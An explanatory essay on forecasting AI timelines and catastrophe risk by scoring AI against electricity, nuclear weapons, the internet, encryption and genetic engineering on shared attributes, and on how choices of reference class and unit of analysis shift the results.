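# Scoring advanced AI on the attributes used to compare historical technologies

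## Why scores on shared attributes change forecasts about AI

Forecasters often predict what a new technology will do by starting from what older technologies did. For advanced artificial intelligence, meaning today's large models and the more capable systems that may follow them, they mostly want to know two things. The first is when AI will reach a given level of ability or change the economy by a given amount. Estimates of these dates are called AI timelines. The second is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of destroyed cities or worse, up to human extinction.

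Advanced AI has too short a record to settle either question, so writers use the records of other technologies. The past technologies scored alongside AI, called the comparison set, are electricity, the internet, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and encryption. Their histories differ so much that the choice among them can affect the forecast more than anything else does.

### How a forecast from precedent works

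Reference class forecasting is a careful way to predict a new case from past ones. A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that group, or how long it took. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) divides the method into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the cases to be comparable, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new case in that distribution to find the most likely result. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will speed up or delay the new case.

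Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long they thought the job would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone pressed the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. About 40 percent of them had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

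The story works because a curriculum team clearly belongs with other curriculum teams. Transport planners can choose a reference class almost as easily. By Flyvbjerg's figures, cost forecasts missed by 44.7 percent on average for rail and 20.4 percent for roads, and a planner building a railway knows to use the rail figure. With AI, people disagree about which reference class to use. Flyvbjerg warns that a class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent, which would include human extinction.

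The method is also circular. The forum post *Multitudinous outside views* points out that a forecaster has to choose the reference class using a prior idea of similarity. In remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise choosing more than one class, checking the statistics for each, and thinking harder if they disagree. For AI, the statistics from different classes differ by orders of magnitude.

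### From codes to a nearest neighbour

Scoring makes that prior idea of similarity explicit, so that other people can dispute it. An attribute is a feature on which people compare technologies, such as how much of the economy uses them. To code a technology is to give it a score, called a code, on one attribute, and the person who does this is a coder. A codebook is a set of written rules that define what each score means and what evidence a coder needs before giving it. Once AI and the older technologies have all been coded, as in a few published tables, AI's nearest neighbour is the past technology whose codes differ least from its own.

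In an invented example, coders score technologies from 1 to 5 on two attributes, generality and destructive ceiling (the worst harm a technology could plausibly do). Electricity gets 5 and 1, and nuclear weapons get 1 and 5. A coder who gives AI 5 and 2 places it one point from electricity (0 + 1) and seven from nuclear weapons (4 + 3). Another coder who gives AI 4 and 5 places it five points from electricity (1 + 4) and three from nuclear weapons (3 + 0). The two coders nearly agree about generality. They match AI to different technologies mainly because they disagree about the worst harm it could do.

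### Electricity or nuclear weapons

A coder might score AI much like electricity. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Yet by 1900 motors supplied under 5 percent of the mechanical drive power in American factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of American factory power at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. They date the major productivity gains to the 1920s, about four decades after Edison's stations. Much of the delay arose because factory owners still had working plants built around steam and water power, and scrapping them did not pay. The big savings came when firms put up new single-storey buildings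 with a separate motor for each machine. Electricity caused no civilisational disaster, so a forecaster who treats it as AI's nearest neighbour expects decades of gradual adoption and a low risk of catastrophe.

The coder might score AI much like nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates the discovery of fission to December 1938, the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942, the first bomb test to 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima to three weeks later. The bomb destroyed the city less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and two years and eight months after the chain reaction proved the principle. A forecaster using this precedent would want safeguards ready before the technology had any visible effects.

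Part of the gap arises because the nuclear dates run to the first working weapon, while the electrical dates run to wide use. Electricity was also quick to reach a first working product. Edison and Joseph Swan had usable light bulbs in the late 1870s, and Edison was selling power within a year of building his stations. So a forecaster also has to decide which outcome to time, and the codes are relevant to that choice. The time to the first sufficiently capable system is the relevant measure if the worst harm from AI needs only one such system, but the time to wide use is the better guide if AI's effects depend on millions of firms changing how they work.

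Writers on AI often choose which historical technology to compare it with, usually without explicitly scoring attributes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, acknowledge that AI is general-purpose like electricity, but they prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because the electricity comparison plays down the danger to national security. In effect, they give dual use and destructive ceiling more weight than generality. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its breadth, and earlier waves of computing in its continuity with what came before. Even on risk, he finds that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology because it spreads much faster and has far lower barriers to entry.

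Scholarship on nuclear precedents is split in the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works typically justify the comparison by pointing to dual use and the scale of possible harm. Critics answer that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is intangible software, and that private firms lead its development. All of these claims can be true at once, and the dispute is over which attributes should count most. Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity, since itLsupplies a vocabulary for deterrence, warns of policies that failed, and makes it acceptable to discuss bold proposals. That seems right for policy, but a base rate from nuclear history is useful for forecasting AI only to the extent that AI resembles nuclear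 weapons.

### How far the numbers move

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks. The starting estimate for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

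One of the classes consists of past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so the raw frequency is zero, which is not a believable forecast for anything new. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard way of expressing near-ignorance about an unknown rate, and updates it on *n* inventions that turned out not to cause extinction. The result is:

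estimated chance of extinction = 0.5 / (1 + *n*) = 1 / (2 + 2*n*)

Grouping the threatening inventions into ten broad categories gives an estimate of about 4.5 percent (1/22) for the first ten years. Counting them one by one gives roughly ninety inventions and an estimate of about 0.5 percent. The history is the same in both cases, so the eightfold drop in estimated risk comes only from how the inventions are grouped.

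The choice of class also changes forecasts of large economic and social change. Freitas-Groff puts the chance that an invention transforms the world over fifty years at 1.3 percent if the class is historic inventions in general, and at 17.8 percent if the class is inventions with a plausible story for how they would do so. Moving AI from the wide class to the narrow one multiplies the forecast by about fourteen. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that membership of these classes is subjective. Sceptics call the resulting dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones a high or a low forecast depends on. This is a fair reply, and also the best argument for writing the codes down.

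The formula also shows the limits of forecasting from a nearest neighbour. With a single harmless precedent, *n* = 1, it gives 1 in 4, a figure that depends far more on the prior than on history. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, suggests 20 to 30 past projects as a typical minimum for a reference class. Because a nearest neighbour is only one case, it can help a forecaster find the right sort of history but cannot supply a frequency.

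### The six attributes

Six attributes cover most of what people argue about when they compare AI with older technologies.

- Generality is the breadth of a technology's use across the economy, and it bears on timelines, because a general-purpose technology (one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions) may need new workplaces and skills before it pays off.
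- Speed of diffusion is how fast a technology goes from first use to wide and intensive use, and it bears on both forecasts, since rapid spread brings the effects forward and leaves less time for safeguards.
- Capital intensity is the money and equipment that developing or using a technology takes, relative to the economy or the actor, and it bears on both, since high costs can slow development and keep dangerous versions in few hands. The Manhattan Project, by the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give, consumed 0.4 percent of US GDP.
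- Dual use means having both civilian and military, or both beneficial and harmful, applications, and it bears on catastrophe.
- Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction, and it bears on both, since such a system can take over work sooner and can also do harm that nobody ordered.
- Destructive ceiling is the greatest harm a technology could plausibly cause, as distinct from its likely or past harm, and it bears on catastrophe.

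The normal-technology and transformative-AI views amount to different scores for AI on this list of attributes. In the first view, society will absorb and control AI much as it did earlier general-purpose technologies. In the second, AI may bring as much change as the industrial revolution or more, possibly within years.

### Why coders disagree

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's Nukes to North Korea AI Chip Analogy* reports. That April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a milder comparison in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the head of the chip maker Nvidia. He said computing power is like enriched uranium, with good uses and bad ones. Huang called it a lousy analogy and later said that, by Patel's logic,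 one could say the same of electricity. Patel and Huang disagreed in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Patel and Huang had different objects in mind. Patel was talking about a model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's account had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Huang was talking about an industry. He said AI "is not just a model" and described it as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications among the layers above. Elsewhere he was talking only about the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* reports him saying that a billion people own Nvidia's processors and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. His argument addresses how widely the chips have spread, but leaves open the destructive ceiling of what a very large number of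 them can run. A coder could sensibly give a hacking model a high ceiling and a household graphics card a low one without contradiction. Coders can avoid this confusion by settling the unit of analysis, the thing that receives the code, before anyone scores it.

Coders who agree on what they are scoring can still read the scale differently. Patel conceded that AI computing power "is not a nuclear weapon" but held that it enables a kind of weapon. Huang thought the same reasoning would also apply to microprocessors and memory chips. Neither denied that the model could find vulnerabilities. They differed over how much a technology must contribute to an attack before it counts as a weapon. On a five-point scale with no written definitions, that difference can easily lead one coder to give a 4 and another a 2. A codebook can fix this, for instance by reserving the top score for technologies that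 could destroy a city.

Other disagreements are about facts. Patel cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's computing power and argued that the shortfall leaves time to patch software. Huang answered that China has abundant energy, can link large numbers of older chips together, and has already passed the threshold that Patel feared. Huang also said that the United States has a hundred times more computing power than anywhere else, so their disagreement was really about how much computing power a dangerous model needs, rather than the size of the lead. A codebook can't settle that question, which directly affects the codes for capital intensity and diffusion, but evidence can where it exists. When the answer depends on the future, such as what the next generation of models will be able to do, two careful coders may still give different codes, and the forecaster has to run the comparison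 with both.

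## Published tables that score AI beside older technologies

Only a few writers have scored AI and older technologies on the same list of attributes. Most of them did so to advise governments on controlling AI, and they picked their technologies and attributes for that purpose. A forecaster who reuses their scores is therefore also relying on those choices.

### Allen and Chan's five dimensions

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan reviewed how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. According to Hatz, they stressed goals such as keeping the American lead, supporting peaceful uses and limiting catastrophic risk. They rated technologies low, moderate or high on five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual use and difficulty of monitoring. They rated AI high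 on destructive potential, dual use and difficulty of monitoring, and described both its cost and its complexity as "diverse, but potentially low".

If AI fulfils that potential, it will be dangerous, cheap and hard to monitor, a particularly bad combination for governments. Nuclear weapons are also dangerous, but a bomb programme is expensive and hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders.

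"Diverse, but potentially low" is an awkward code because "diverse" means that AI covers many things with different costs, and "potentially" makes the rating a prediction. A forecaster can't use it to calculate how far AI is from aerospace on cost. Allen and Chan were probably right not to force a single rating, but a codebook needs a rule for such cases.

### Vermeer's four characteristics

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a simpler yes-or-no scale for four characteristics of four technologies, with one exception for the internet. Its table has no column for AI, so the codes in the last column below come from the report's text, which covers only generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code).

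| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering | AI, from Vermeer's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes, but no in one scenario |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the hardware needed |

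The "yes" for risk is based on Vermeer's remark that people have linked AI with dangers to human safety and national security since its beginnings. He treats AI as dual-use in his comparisons with both nuclear technology and encryption.

Yes-or-no codes don't show how large a difference is. Nuclear technology and encryption both get a "yes" for risk, although nuclear technology could end civilisation and encryption mostly made intelligence agencies' work harder. Vermeer judges that the security risks from spreading encryption are likely smaller than those people now consider for AI.

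He limits his "no" for genetic engineering on dual use to biotechnology policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for splicing together DNA from different organisms. He deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons. Someone coding the whole field today would almost certainly answer yes.

The row on physical assets is harder to apply to AI. The internet and encryption both run on computer hardware, but Vermeer marks the internet "yes" and encryption "no" because governments gained some control over the internet through its physical equipment, while American export rules failed to stop the spread of encryption software. AI's end products are also digital, including the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). For now, chips give governments a physical means of controlling AI, but Vermeer warns that this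 may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

### Is AI cheap or expensive to enter?

The two reports differ most sharply on the barriers to entry. Allen and Chan thought cost and complexity could be low, but Vermeer lists an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise among the things AI shares with nuclear technology.

Vermeer takes his judgement from a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas on nuclear arms control and military AI, published only a year after Allen and Chan's report. Both judgements therefore date from well before ChatGPT. The soaring cost of training the largest models in the seven years between the two reports is unlikely to explain the difference.

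A better explanation is that "entering AI" can mean several activities, some much harder than others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) scores AI beside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. It rates AI's entry barriers as high for building the most advanced models and lower for replicating and deploying models. Klyman and Piliero describe the same split. Few actors have the computing power to build an advanced model, but anyone can download many models that are just one generation behind. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent shortcut, since a country that has seen its neighbour test a bomb still has to obtain its own bomb-grade material.

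Vermeer's advice depends heavily on the cost code. He sketches three futures. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear governance. If it poses minimal risks, he would look to the internet. If it poses substantial risks but has few barriers to entry, he prefers the model of genetic engineering and treats encryption as a warning against heavy-handed controls. AI is dangerous in both the nuclear and genetic-engineering futures, which differ in how much it costs to build and whether governments can monitor the hardware. Simple calculations on the RAND table can show how much changing one code alters the match between AI and the older technologies.

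The reports also differ on the difficulty of monitoring, which Allen and Chan rate as high and Vermeer leaves open. Hatz's review includes a more hopeful analysis by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors might reduce the problem to a level they have handled with nuclear weapons if they concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. The review also covers work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware but note that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to detect. A code of "high" seems right for software that has already spread but too pessimistic for a data centre full of specialised chips.

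### What the two reports leave out

Neither Allen and Chan's dimensions nor Vermeer's characteristics include generality, speed of diffusion or autonomy, and neither report includes electricity among its past cases. Someone scoring AI with only their attributes and cases therefore could not conclude that it most resembles electricity.

Adding an attribute can quickly change how AI compares with older technologies. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) compares dual-use technologies by how widely they spread and how much they can destroy. Railways spread widely but had no destructive potential, while nuclear technologies have great destructive capacity but have stayed relatively secure under government control. On this account, neither precedent fits AI, which combines wide spread with the potential for substantial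 destruction.

Other scorings cover a single question in depth. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's dataset is about dual use, and the Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions by overall impact.

### Why longer lists do not settle the matter

Even a long list of attributes may not settle which precedent is closest. Klyman and Piliero list ten attributes that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that are true only of AI. They conclude that the differences matter more, based on a few of the twenty entries, above all that AI development is spread across many firms and countries and that AI products are easy to copy.

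The entries in these tables also overlap. The similarities list dual use separately from military applications, and arms races separately from an advantage for great powers. The differences list AI as decentralised, led by the private sector and often openly available, which are at least related. Splitting one similarity into three entries would make AI look more like nuclear weapons without any new evidence.

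Dasdan has to make a similar choice when he combines scores into a "Tragedy Index", which is separate from his eight-dimension comparison. The index adds up his ratings of how severely various problems suffer from failures of cooperation. The governance of transformative AI breakthroughs scores highest, above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. Dasdan calls the index heuristic, meaning a rough aid to judgement. He had the arithmetic checked in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs, but the ratings themselves are one author's judgement.

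*Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that no precedent closely matches AI across more than fifty dimensions relevant to governance. This is surely true, but few technologies would closely match each other on that many dimensions, and a forecaster would be left with no precedents. A shorter list would be more useful, provided its attributes overlap little and each is clearly linked to the outcome being forecast.

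### What scholars count in the nuclear comparison

Hatz's review gives the widest view of how scholars compare AI with a single older technology. These are the points that come up most in the 43 works:

| Similarities that scholars cite | Differences that scholars cite |
|---|---|
| Potential to transform society | AI has uses across the whole economy |
| Dual use | AI is intangible software |
| Origins in scientific breakthroughs | AI is progressing at unprecedented speed |
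| Strategic importance to states | Private industry leads AI, while states controlled nuclear technology early on |
| Possible harm on a global scale | AI is much harder to monitor and verify |
| | The world has no consensus on AI's risks like the one after Hiroshima |

Only some of these belong in a forecast. The consensus after Hiroshima resulted from the bombing, so a forecaster who counts the lack of a similar consensus on AI as a difference is partly scoring AI on whether a catastrophe has already happened. Klyman and Piliero's list has the same problem, since one of its differences is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", which was also true of nuclear weapons in July 1945.

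Hatz has good examples for her claim that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. Cold War strategists developed the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it. The older idea helps them describe the new situation, including how it differs from the old one.

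Failures can be just as instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Someone designing an AI treaty can learn from that even if AI is nothing like uranium. Hatz adds that we can also learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. In such cases, the lesson comes from the differences between the two technologies.

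Her review can show that people have found uses for the analogy, but not how often it misleads, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. A paper whose author looked at the history, decided that it was irrelevant and wrote about aviation instead would not be among the 43.

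She also finds that scholars mean different things by "nuclear". Some study the years from the discovery of fission to the first bomb test, some study Cold War deterrence, and some study the safety rules for power stations. These three subjects would get very different codes on cost, dual use and destructive ceiling.

### A scale from 0 to 4

None of these scorings covers all six attributes, so the comparisons that follow use an illustrative scale made for the purpose. Nobody has tested whether independent coders would apply it in the same way, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

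Each technology gets a whole-number score from 0 to 4 on each attribute. A past technology anchors each end of the scale, so coders can compare AI with something familiar instead of guessing what "high" means.

| Attribute | Anchor for 0 | Anchor for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Nuclear weapons, which have one narrow purpose | Electricity, which most of the economy uses |
| Speed of diffusion | Nuclear weapons, which ten states have acquired in about eighty years | The internet, which was in everyday use in rich countries about ten years after its privatisation in 1995 |
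| Capital intensity | Encryption, which individuals can write and copy as software | Nuclear weapons, which took a national programme to develop |
| Dual use | Nuclear weapons, which have almost no civilian use | Encryption, which protects banks and armies with the same methods |
| Autonomy | Electricity, which has no goals and chooses nothing | The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find, track and fire at missiles without a human order |
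| Destructive ceiling | Electricity, whose shocks and fires stay local | Nuclear weapons, which could threaten civilisation in a large war |

Four of the five technologies in the comparison set come from Vermeer, with nuclear technology narrowed to weapons. The fifth, electricity, fills a gap in both reports. The Phalanx is not part of the set and appears only because none of the five acts much on its own.

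Vermeer chose his four partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. All five also changed the world. No technology that promised much and then faded, such as supersonic passenger flight, can be AI's nearest neighbour here, so a forecaster cannot use the set to estimate how likely AI is to disappoint.

Nuclear weapons score 0 on dual use because the weapons are scored alone, even though dual use is one of the most common reasons for comparing AI with nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero note that two processes unique to bomb-making, enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium, have no peaceful purpose. A coder who scored nuclear technology as a whole, including reactors, might give it a 3, which could narrow the gap between AI and its nuclear precedent by up to three points.

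AI gets a range of scores when the evidence is unclear or the score depends on which aspect of AI is being measured. On capital intensity, a scorer might turn Allen and Chan's "potentially low" into a 1 and Vermeer's "extremely high threshold" into a 4. Encryption scores 0 and nuclear weapons score 4, so AI would be one point from encryption at the low end of its range and level with nuclear weapons at the high end. The midpoint of 2.5 would be a poor choice because it reflects neither the cost of running a downloaded model nor the cost of training one of the most advanced models.

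Because the scale is anchored to historical examples, a technology that could do more damage than nuclear weapons would still get the top score of 4 for destructive ceiling, the same as nuclear weapons. A 4 therefore means "at least as destructive as nuclear weapons". If AI could cause human extinction, the scale would make it look closer to its precedents than it is.

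## Deciding what counts as the technology being scored

A coder scoring AI on the 0-to-4 scale first has to decide what "AI" refers to. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas observes that people use the word for "widely different artifacts, practices, or systems". He collects dozens of framings of AI, including as a field of science, a product, a weapon and a strategic asset comparable to nuclear weapons. The framing largely determines which precedents come to mind. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, human combatants, child soldiers and animals in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international law.

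### Six possible units

The table lists six things a coder might be scoring, each with past counterparts of roughly the same breadth.

| Unit of analysis | Example from AI | Rough counterpart in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Deep learning | Nuclear fission, or splicing DNA |
| Model | GPT-5 | One design of generator or bomb |
| Product | ChatGPT | The electric light, or a web browser |
| Class of applications | Software that finds and exploits security flaws | Nuclear weapons, or electric motors in factories |
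| Whole field | Everything people call AI | Electricity, or nuclear technology |
| Future system | AI that outperforms people at most tasks | The atomic bomb as physicists pictured it in 1939 |

Deep learning is a way of building software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training produces a model, and a product combines one or more models with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A company can also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, so models and products don't correspond one to one.

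The extra software changes the codes. A filter that blocks harmful requests reduces the harm a product can do, so a coder might give ChatGPT a lower destructive ceiling than the bare models inside it. "Scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world, raises autonomy without changing the model.

A future system is the hardest unit to score because nobody can test it. Someone who expects it to be catastrophic will give it a 4 on destructive ceiling and find that nuclear weapons are now a close match. They will then take the match as a reason to expect catastrophe, even though the score that produced it already assumed catastrophe.

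### A frontier model and a downloaded one

Even among models, the codes can differ greatly. Developers mostly keep frontier models, the most advanced at a given time, on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

Capital intensity changes most depending on what counts as the technology. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic as a whole spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The final training run costs less than the research behind it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the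 final training runs for the models it released.

At the other extreme, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. A frontier developer and a person with a graphics card still belong at opposite ends of the scale.

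Diffusion also differs between hosted and open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can fix or withdraw it for every user at once. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, its users can remove the safeguards more easily, and its developer cannot monitor how they use it.

On a scale of five whole numbers, the best open-weight and closed models will often get the same code for destructive ceiling, because open-weight models follow the frontier closely. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received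 the fixes. The best open-weight model now probably deserves the ceiling that the frontier deserved half a year ago.

### One code or several

One argument for giving AI a single code is that AI systems have much in common. Developers of general-purpose models need the same specialised chips, large datasets and scarce engineers, and most leading models use the same design, the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups systems that write text, make videos, steer robots and predict the shapes of molecules as general-purpose AI. One model can serve many uses, and a flaw in it can pass into every product built on it. Scoring chatbots and coding assistants separately may therefore mean scoring the same model twice.

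Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who developed the normal-technology view, also treat AI as one thing when they forecast its effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they chose "normal technology" over "a normal technology" because their thesis applies to everything people call AI, not only to language models.

Yet the same two writers argue against treating AI as a single technology. In a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil*, which appears in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024), they imagine a world whose only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. In their view, ChatGPT and the software banks use to judge loan applicants differ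 just as much in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. In Princeton Engineering's *Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, Kapoor says that the technologies called AI "often have nothing to do with each other".

These positions are compatible because the forecast is about how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology, while the book is about which products work. Banks and hospitals may take decades to absorb very different kinds of software. Giving all AI a single code could therefore be reasonable for speed of diffusion but misleading for destructive ceiling. This complicates a nearest-neighbour comparison, which adds up the differences across six attributes and so makes sense only if all six codes describe the same thing.

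Vermeer thinks that even generative AI "is not a monolithic technology", because its applications differ in their users, costs, benefits and risks. That is true, but the vehicle argument is a stronger objection to scoring everything people call AI than to scoring general-purpose models, because one language model can both draft a letter and look for security flaws, while a bicycle can't do a truck's job.

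### When scholars treat AI as a weapon

Another mistake is to score AI at one level of generality and its precedent at another. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) criticize much military scholarship for treating AI as a fairly narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. They think AI plausibly meets economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology and that electricity is its closest military precedent.

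The process by which a general-purpose technology changes armed forces is called a general-purpose military transformation. It works through many separate innovations instead of one decisive weapon, and it also makes the factories that supply the armed forces more productive. Armies and navies need new skills, new organisation and supporting equipment to use the technology, so buying one electric generator doesn't count as electrifying an army, and the largest effects come only after a long delay.

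To test the idea, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. Electricity took much longer. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Radar arrived only in the 1940s. Contemporaries also wrongly expected electricity to produce death rays, when its actual military uses were searchlights, telephones and better aiming of naval guns.

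Russia also came much closer to matching Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. A navy could run submarines with a small pool of specialists, but electrification needed an industry of engineers and suppliers, which Russia lacked.

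A forecaster who compares all of AI with the submarine would expect it to transform armed forces in little more than a decade, while a comparison with electricity suggests about four decades. Ding and Dafoe count those four decades from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and arrive at around the 2050s.

This date also depends on the unit. They count four decades from the start of a method, deep learning. Counting from the start of the whole field in the 1950s would put the date in the 1990s, and counting from the release of a product, ChatGPT, in 2022 would put it in the 2060s.

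The study covers only one general-purpose technology, electricity, in depth, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that some AI systems have an autonomy that electricity lacks. Scoring a broad technology as a whole can also obscure narrow uses that arrive early. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, decades before any army had electrified. For someone worried about a single dangerous application of AI, the mines are a more relevant precedent than the slow electrification of armies.

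### Past technologies pose the same problem

Electricity's reputation for slow diffusion rests largely on one application, the electric motor. David and Wright's factory figures cover motors in American manufacturing but leave out electric light and the telegraph, which was carrying commercial messages by the 1840s. A coder who uses those figures to score electricity as a whole is scoring only the electric motor.

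The internet has a similar ambiguity. An official American definition from 1995, which Vermeer cites, describes a global system of linked networks with services running on top of it. The web is one of those services. Researchers connected the first computers on the internet's forerunner, ARPANET, in 1969, and the web opened to the public in 1991. If everyday use in rich countries arrived around 2005, it took about 35 years for the network but only about 15 for the web. The 0-to-4 scale counts from privatisation in 1995, so its top anchor for diffusion fits the commercial internet better than the network as a whole.

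Whether to score nuclear weapons alone or all nuclear technology matters more for some forecasts than for others. Ding and Dafoe note that fission had few military applications besides the bomb, so scoring only weapons leaves little out of a military comparison. An economic comparison would be missing power stations, which account for most of the technology's economic impact.

### Rules for combining codes

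One remedy is to give each class of AI its own row, with its own codes and nearest neighbour. Vermeer does much the same in his three futures, matching each kind of AI to a different precedent. He adds the condition that people must be able to separate the research and development behind each kind, which is difficult when one model serves many uses.

Separate rows also leave the forecaster to combine the results. Suppose three classes of AI each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the three chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

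1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 5.9 percent

If all three classes run on the same model and would fail together, the chance is only 2 percent. The rows don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Coders can instead keep a single row for AI and combine its uses by different rules. For destructive ceiling they take the maximum across uses, because one sufficiently dangerous use is enough for a catastrophe and any number of harmless ones won't cancel it. For economic attributes such as speed of diffusion they take an average, because the economic effect builds up from many uses. Generality needs no such rule, since it already describes how many uses there are. The codes and shares below are invented:

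| Use of AI | Share of AI spending | Destructive ceiling | Speed of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 60 percent | 1 | 4 |
| Loan scoring | 30 percent | 0 | 2 |
| Hacking tools | 10 percent | 3 | 1 |

AI scores 3 on destructive ceiling if the score is the maximum across its uses, but a simple average would give 1.3 and hide the high score for hacking tools. On speed of diffusion, AI scores 2.3 with a simple average and 3.1 when each use is weighted by its share of spending. The choice of weights can therefore matter about as much as the codes assigned to each use. Without weights, a coder could raise or lower the average by listing more minor uses.

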